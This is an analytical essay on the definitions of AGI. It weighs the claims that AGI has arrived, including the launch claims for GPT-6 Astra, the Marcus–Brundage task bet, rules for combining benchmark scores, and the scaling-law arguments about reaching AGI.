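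The third premise depends on "general" meaning "universal", which it doesn't in ordinary English. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but sends some patients elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters a great deal when it names the goal of a whole field. Their reply is a reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't show that the definitions are incoherent.

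Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also do tasks that people can't. Even if researchers measure only how quickly a system learns, they still have to choose which tasks it should learn, and the word "important" leaves that choice open. People who disagree about which tasks are important will also disagree about whether a system has reached this goal.

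In their 2025 position paper, *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides people's different goals. Another is generality debt, their term for putting off decisions about what a system is for by appealing to its generality. They recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing several different approaches, and giving more disciplines and communities a say.

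The history of the Microsoft contract is an example of the first of these traps. The two companies used the same term for years and still needed a profit figure, and later a panel, to decide when it applied. A broad goal may help a research programme in its early years by bringing together people who would never have agreed on a narrow one, but a contract or a law needs a condition that people can check.

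### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, would keep the term on condition that people say what it is relative to. For him the statement "A is an AGI" is incomplete, in the same way as "A is to the left". The complete form is

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where T is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. Without these, the claim is undefined, so it can't even be false.

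He rejects the definition of AGI as a universal problem solver, whether or not the class of problems is restricted. An unrestricted class includes problems that no computer can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If someone restricts the class until a system can solve everything in it, the system counts as universal only because of the restriction. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require anyone to pick environments by hand, but its weights play the same role as μ, and Leike and Hutter showed that these weights depend on the choice of reference computer.

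The average score can depend heavily on μ. For example, a system that does every office task perfectly and fails every repair task averages 0.9 if 90% of the tasks are office tasks, but 0.5 if only half are.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution μ can stop a system from counting as an AGI. This can happen if the definition includes a cut-off. Suppose an AGI must succeed on at least 90% of tasks, and a system succeeds on every office task but no others. It passes when 90% of the tasks are office tasks and fails when 89% are, although its average score falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Any cut-off that turns a score into a yes or no has this effect, including the pass mark of a driving test.

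His last result is that no program can correctly decide for every system whether it is an AGI, even when the tasks and the budget are fixed. This rules out a perfect general method of certification, which nobody has for people either. Researchers can still test one system on randomly chosen tasks and estimate how often it succeeds.

Few of the definitions address all four of the requirements below, so some entries are inferences from their wording.

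| Definition | Learning | Bodily skill | Autonomy | Human-like process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in all computable environments | In practice, since the environments are unfamiliar | No | Yes, but the environment sets the goal | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Only if most valuable work needs it | Yes | No |
| $100 billion in profits | No | No | No | No |
| Levels of AGI | Yes, as one kind of task | No | No, a separate scale covers it | No |
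| Profile of a well-educated adult | Yes, including lasting memory | No | Not stated | Partly, since it tests for human abilities |
| Wang's adaptation | Yes | No | Partly, since it must handle unforeseen problems | No, but it must work with limited resources |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Yes | Only if the experiments need it | Yes | No |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Yes, and quickly | Yes, for important physical tasks | Not stated | No |

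## Whether AGI has arrived: one model judged by several definitions

In February 2026, seven months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment article that AGI had already arrived. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), starts from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They set no exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. Instead, they compare current models with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it.

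Chen and colleagues also reject several common requirements for general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, these include perfect performance, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of people. Nobody performs perfectly or masters everything, so a definition that people satisfy can't require either. They treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it, and would therefore reject the $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

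They sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third for AGI because so few people reach it. In a March 2025 Turing test, judges thought GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, more often than they thought the actual people were.

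The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We know this from what they say and do, since nobody looks inside their heads to check.
3. The same kind of evidence should count equally for a machine.
4. Current language models provide as much of this evidence as people do, and often more.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

Inferring intelligence from behaviour requires inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. The main rival hypothesis is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues complain that defenders of this hypothesis always predict failure just beyond what models can already do. The complaint is fair when a sceptic never says in advance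 which problems a model will fail to solve.

### Objections to the inference

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the starting definition. A large enough lookup table, such as Block's imaginary machine, could do any task that people can set and answer by keyboard, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. If so, a definition that mentions only tasks assumes without argument that the process behind the answers doesn't matter.

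Maudlin also rejects the third premise. When a person answers well, we usually know that she has a human brain and isn't looking things up on a phone, and this knowledge is part of our evidence. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick glance is normally enough unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

Maudlin is right that behaviour isn't all the evidence, but this doesn't show that language models lack intelligence. When another commenter pressed him, he replied that language models show an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the visible universe. That reply begs the question in the other direction, because it assumes the models are unintelligent. And if everything we know about a system counts as evidence, so do experiments such as the Dallas one, which changed an intermediate step inside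 Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a lookup table has no such step.

In a later letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection, that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. He argues that intelligence is the only available explanation for human behaviour because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. But engineers know that language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, and he considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for.

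No machine could meet this standard if its designers understood it completely, and people would fail it too if neuroscience fully explained the brain. Token prediction also describes what developers trained the model to do, but doesn't explain why the model solves one new problem and fails at another. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

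### Bodies, goals and memory

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds the article inconsistent. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it an anthropocentric bias when critics object that models have no bodies. They cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They could answer Story by excluding the control of movement from "cognitive tasks". The definition would then be consistent but narrower, and someone would still have to decide whether driving a car, LeCun's example, is a cognitive task.

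They concede that models don't form independent goals, and that even programming agents typically act only when a user starts a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, because the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Will Conner objects that this may hold for intelligence but not for *general* intelligence, which plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as autonomous. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters because a perfect oracle might have general intelligence but would not be AGI under the charter.

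Their reply on learning efficiency has a similar weakness. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

The lack of lasting memory is harder to judge. David Duffy, also on Daily Nous, compares a model that can't recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory. He doesn't think such memory loss stops a person from being generally intelligent. His comparison supports Chen and colleagues if AGI means having the kind of intelligence people have, but not if it means being able to replace an employee, because many jobs take months to learn.

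The evidence also comes from several systems, which makes it harder to judge any one of them. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since companies decide where GPT-4 ends and GPT-5 begins. He doubts that a model is one thing at all. That seems too strong, because developers can identify a set of weights exactly. But if one model passes a Turing test and another wins an olympiad medal, it doesn't follow that either could do both.

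### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

At the launch briefing for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said of the creation of AGI, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Business Standard notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI.

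Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reports that the rest of his post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. Both men profit from the AI boom, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

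Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang defined it there as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, a definition his September post didn't mention. If AGI already existed in March, Astra can't have been its arrival, unless Huang had changed his definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman, who shared Huang's post, as saying that the AGI era has begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", a claim that no test of Astra could refute.

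Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. The society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do jobs that people are paid to do, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

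The comparison found many gaps in the evidence. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks for a creation that the system's designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed abilities. The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

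### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus replied to Huang that declaring victory without a definition "simply muddies the waters", and offered a list of ten tasks as a definition. The list came from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity if AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if they can't.

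They describe four tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. In the order of their list, the tasks are:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and its plot twists and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
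- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't an expert.
- **The most proficient people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a program can verify.

The six tasks for ordinary adults and experts aren't enough for a pass, so a system must also complete at least two of the four hardest. Almost no human could pass. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but the bet is older than that definition and requires much more. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar criticism, that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Failing the bet is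 therefore weak evidence that a system falls short of an ordinary person's general intelligence, and failing the film task would be much better evidence.

On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Within days, Business Today reported that he had said Astra succeeds at one or two. The most likely are the video games, because of its success on ARC-AGI-3, and the conversion of proofs, because of its work on Navier–Stokes. But the ARC games are small pictures controlled by a few keys, and the bet requires success at almost any game. For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage later specified 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and a system has to convert all of them correctly.

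A system that invents facts would fail on the obituaries and the legal briefs. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra's rate of such errors in OpenAI's internal tests was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a fall from 92% to 51%. The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither measures how often a complete legal brief would be free of invented cases.

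### Verdicts on one model

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of ability, psychological profiles or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and asks others to repeat it. The verdict on learning efficiency needs rechecking because it relied on the winning score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which newer models have far surpassed.

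The table below does the same for Astra. Again, the verdicts are not those of the definitions' authors.

| Definition or test | Evidence available | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' general intelligence | They think earlier models had already reached the expert tier | Met, if they are right about the earlier models |
| Turing's imitation game | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 | Untested, probably met |
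| OpenAI's charter | Scores on office tasks, but no comparison with people across most paid work | Untested |
| Huang's $1 billion company | No example of a company that Astra built | Untested |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | No ranking against skilled adults across a wide range of tasks | Untested |
| Profile of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and Astra also learns without changing its weights | Not met, unless notes count as memory, and otherwise untested |
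| Learning efficiency | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, with the adapter | Met in these games, untested elsewhere |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Helped to improve a result about gaps between prime numbers | Untested for independent research |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Marcus credits it with one or two | Not met |

The most common verdict is "untested", even though developers publish scores for dozens of benchmarks. Most benchmarks compare models with each other or report the share of tasks completed. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a series of steps. Judging whether Astra outperforms people, as the charter requires, would also require human scores on the same tasks.

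Evidence since the launch has been less favourable to Astra. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol. On a version of GDPval, Astra ranked significantly lower than its predecessor. These results cast doubt on a general leap in ability but, like the earlier evidence, they don't show whether either model does the work better than a person.

The economist Basil Halperin looks at interest rates instead. He told Roytburg that each percentage point of extra growth should add about a point to real interest rates, so investors who expected AGI to bring 10% growth would push rates towards 10%. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but Astra added little to that rise. Interest rates are evidence of what investors expect, and an AGI that was expensive or slow to spread might not raise growth much for years.

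### Which people, which tasks and which equipment

Several of these verdicts depend on choices that the definitions leave open. Aguilera Briones observes, for example, that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was responding to the idea that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities. A single such failure would refute that claim, but it would hardly matter under Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires only *almost all* cognitive tasks. The verdict also depends on the comparison group, since matching the median specialist in most fields is harder than matching one well-educated adult. Switching between these comparisons can make the same model look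 superhuman or incompetent.

Choosing which tasks count also involves judging what matters. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies how AI is evaluated, objects that the charter values economic productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She also points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and institutions. A system that does unpaid work could therefore come closer to meeting the definition of AGI, without any change in its abilities, if a government began to pay for that work.

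Equipment also affects a model's score, as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. That gap varied with how much the model reasoned. ARC Prize tested six reasoning-effort settings, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to each task, up to about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks, so a good harness would help Astra in their bet.

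The settings may also explain why, as Live Science notes, a draft of the launch announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute OpenAI's shifting figures to the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get the best score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's own results, 98.6% at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher score. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results still makes a model look better, though here by only 1.3 points.

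### Combining the scores

People who agree on the tasks and the equipment still need an aggregation rule, which turns separate scores into one verdict. Suppose a system is tested on ten abilities and scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth. Its mean score is 90 and its lowest is 0. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also 0 because one score is 0.

These rules all belong to one family. For n scores x₁, …, xₙ, let

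M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. The smaller p is, the less a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another.

The table applies these rules to the example and to the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-5, with each of the ten abilities rescaled to a 0–100 range. It also shows the results when the zero is changed to 1.

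| Rule | Nine at 100, one at 0 | Nine at 100, one at 1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 1 for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90.1 | 57 | 57.1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 63 | 0 | 39 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abilities at 100 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5's mean score puts it more than halfway to the standard of a well-educated adult. Its geometric mean is 0, which implies no progress toward that standard, and GPT-4 also had a geometric mean of 0, with a mean of only 27. The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If a tester gave GPT-5 one point in a hundred for remembering a single fact, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 39, although the system would be practically the same.

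Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the choice between these averages does not affect whether a system counts as AGI. They require a score of 100%, and either average can reach 100% only if every ability does. The choice matters if someone lowers the pass mark or reports progress towards it. With a pass mark of 90%, the system with nine perfect scores is an AGI by the arithmetic mean but scores 0% by the geometric mean. If the ten abilities were ten tasks, it would also pass a rule like Marcus and Brundage's, which requires eight successes and ignores how badly the system does on the other two.

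A strict rule makes sense when the purpose requires every ability. A model that can't remember last week's decisions may be useless as a project manager, however well it writes and calculates, while a translator who receives each text in full may hardly need that kind of memory. But the geometric mean gives an unacceptable result when used to define general intelligence, because a deaf adult with full marks for everything except hearing would score zero.

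## Whether scaling current methods leads to AGI

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile rose, while the scores for speed, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval stayed the same. People who expect scaling to lead to AGI think more of what produced those gains will eventually produce the remaining ones. But developers changed several things between the two models and called most of the changes scaling, so the claim depends on which things developers are supposed to increase.

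### What developers have scaled

In 2020, scaling meant larger pretraining runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that year, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its number of weights, training text and computation grow. Their company, OpenAI, also presented GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called pretraining "a particular scaling recipe". He said companies loved it because they knew they would get something from more data and chips, while research might produce nothing.

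Starting with o1 in 2024, developers also scaled reinforcement learning and the length of the chain of thought. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees this as the same idea. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the hypothesis he set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He thinks clever new methods matter very little compared with seven things: computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, training time, an objective that can keep growing, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. Predicting text is one suitable objective and reaching a goal is another, so on this view reinforcement learning changed nothing essential.

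Amodei also said that scores on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks rise log-linearly with training time. If increasing training from 1 to 10 units adds 10 points, adding another 10 points requires increasing it to 100 units. He was responding to a question in which Patel had pointed out that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining.

Sutskever describes the same shift as a change of method. "I wouldn't even call it scaling," he said. He thinks the question is whether developers are using their computers productively. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a checker grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. He expects developers to add a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something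 went wrong before the game is over.

In 2025 and 2026 much of the progress came from agents, which are models in a harness with tools and checkers. Marcus thinks these agents prove him right about symbolic methods. In 2025 he had already argued, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that two reasoning models supported neurosymbolic AI, his name for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs. In April 2026, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and argued that it is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He cited leaked source code in which a central component of 3,167 lines consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep.

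However, nearly all software contains if-then rules. A reader commenting on Marcus's article pointed out that the service around GPT-3 already used simple string matching to catch unwanted text. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, then hybrids are about as old as commercial language models, and Claude Code isn't a change in approach. Marcus's argument is stronger when the symbolic part does something the model can't do reliably, as when a proof checker rejects a false proof.

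To separate the model's contribution from that of the extra software, researchers would have to test an old and a new model with and without the software. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to this. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and giving Astra the other harness added 37 more, so both the model and the software mattered. But the second harness contains no rules about the games, which makes it poor evidence for symbolic methods. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the 55-point gain came from a larger pretraining run and how much from better training methods.

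Developers have in effect conceded that larger pretraining runs were not enough, or at least were no longer the cheapest way to improve a model. They have not conceded that Amodei's broader hypothesis is wrong, but few results could count against it, since it fits any objective on which models keep improving with more computation. It would be in doubt if further progress depended on hand-written rules or on built-in structure like the brain's. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, compares Amodei's talk of a smooth rise in "cognitive capabilities" to the way people reinterpreted Moore's Law, the old rule about the growth of computer chips, so they could say it still held.

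### The argument from scaling laws

In its original form, for pretraining, the argument has four premises:

1. Prediction error falls predictably as developers add weights, data and computation.
2. Lower prediction error brings new abilities.
3. The abilities that AGI requires are among them.
4. Developers can keep adding weights, data and computation until those abilities appear.
5. So scaling leads to AGI.

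For reinforcement learning, the failure rate on the training tasks would replace prediction error. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### How prediction error falls

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

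L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error due to the model's limited size and to its limited data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's figures and found that these constants fitted it badly. The reported margins of error were also implausibly small, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants, from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

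The table covers both versions for Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It also covers a model with ten times as many weights and training tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the larger model needs 100 times as much computation.

| Constants | Model | E | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Loss |
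|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | Ten times both | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Corrected | Ten times both | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

The correction changes how developers should divide a training budget between weights and data. For a fixed amount of computation C, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). With the published constants, that exponent is 0.45, which favours adding data over adding weights. With the corrected ones, it is 0.51, so the two should grow at almost the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues' other calculations had suggested.

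With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in computation raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token from 13.9% to 15.2%. An infinitely large model with infinite data would reach only 16.2%. This seems to support Sutskever, who told Patel he doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, but small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Most tokens in a text are easy or impossible to predict regardless of the model's ability, and the few that depend on a correct calculation barely affect the average.

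Within the range that researchers have tested, the claim that error falls predictably is about as well supported as anything in the field. But it is an observed regularity, not a law of nature, as Marcus said in the keynote that R&D World quotes, noting that Moore's Law ran out. His examples of scaling running out are weaker. He said that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay", but these are judgements about products, and the formula predicts only loss. Amodei blurs the same distinction when he argues in favour of scaling. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from mid-2026, describes scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities, but he also needs the next premise to get from loss to capabilities.

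### From lower error to new abilities

Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, including three-digit addition, models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

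Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but the score appears to jump. Small slips produce a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi for the same reason. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

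The reply explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make the abilities less real. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits out of five. The scaling argument works equally well whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually, but it provides no rule for calculating which abilities a given loss will bring. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models and had also predicted its success on a set of programming problems, but that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

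### Whether AGI's abilities are among them

Sutskever's main doubt is about generalisation. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he doesn't think evolution explains the whole difference. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but nobody's ancestors needed to write programs, and people still learn to program quickly and reliably. He infers that people have a better way of learning. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) gives the example of a model that fixes a bug, introduces a second one, and brings back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever suspects that developers unintentionally choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so scores rise faster than general ability.

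Amodei answers by analogy with early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and did. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression without having been taught to. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as training broadens from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

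Patel asked Amodei why companies build special training environments to teach models Slack and other office software if models learn so well from what is in front of them. Amodei replied that the aim is breadth, not coverage of every skill. If he is right, a model trained on more kinds of software should get better at programs that were in none of its environments. A developer could test this and publish how performance on those programs changes as more kinds of software are added to training. Without such results, outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned something general or many separate skills.

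Amodei is less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery or writing a novel. But he told Patel that he already sees substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to others. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and attributed part of the remaining 10% to his uncertainty about tasks that are hard to check.

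The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. If Chen and colleagues are right, scaling in the broad sense has already produced general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues require lasting memory, and GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 on that ability. LeCun argues that no amount of text can supply the abilities he considers essential.

### Data, power and money

Human-written text is finite. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 had already used about a twentieth of the central estimate.

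The supply of electricity may allow more growth than the supply of text. The research institute Epoch AI judged in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That run would exceed GPT-4's in scale by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. It would need either one site drawing several gigawatts or several sites working together. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, draws about 0.95 gigawatts.

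Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply roughly 20 training tokens (D) per weight (N). With D = 20N, a run of 6ND = 2 × 10²⁹ operations has about 41 trillion weights and needs about 820 trillion tokens, more than twice the central estimate of all usable text. The supply of human text may therefore limit pretraining before the supply of power does, and a run of that size would need other data, such as video or model-generated text. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the model's own attempts serve as data.

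The spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Three more years of 77% growth would bring annual spending to $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of what the US economy now produces in a year. These sums also pay for serving customers, so they overstate the cost of training. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI and put the total investment in the idea at about half a trillion dollars.

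Developers may also choose to scale more slowly. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* adds an input that money can't easily buy, which is a supply of new problems. It argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without one, and that only slow, expensive work in the real world provides it. A company can generate a million mathematics exercises overnight, but it has to wait a year to see how a hospital's new schedule works over that time. The argument is strongest for jobs with slow feedback and weakest for mathematics, where a model can pose its own problems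 and check the answers.

### Recent measurements

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number and adjusts for their difficulty. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21. These figures come from several Epoch AI pages, which differ slightly from edition to edition.

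The index's faster growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled, but it doesn't show that larger pretraining runs are the cause, because it coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The index is mainly relevant to definitions of AGI that average performance over many tests. Like any average, it can rise while an essential ability stays at zero.

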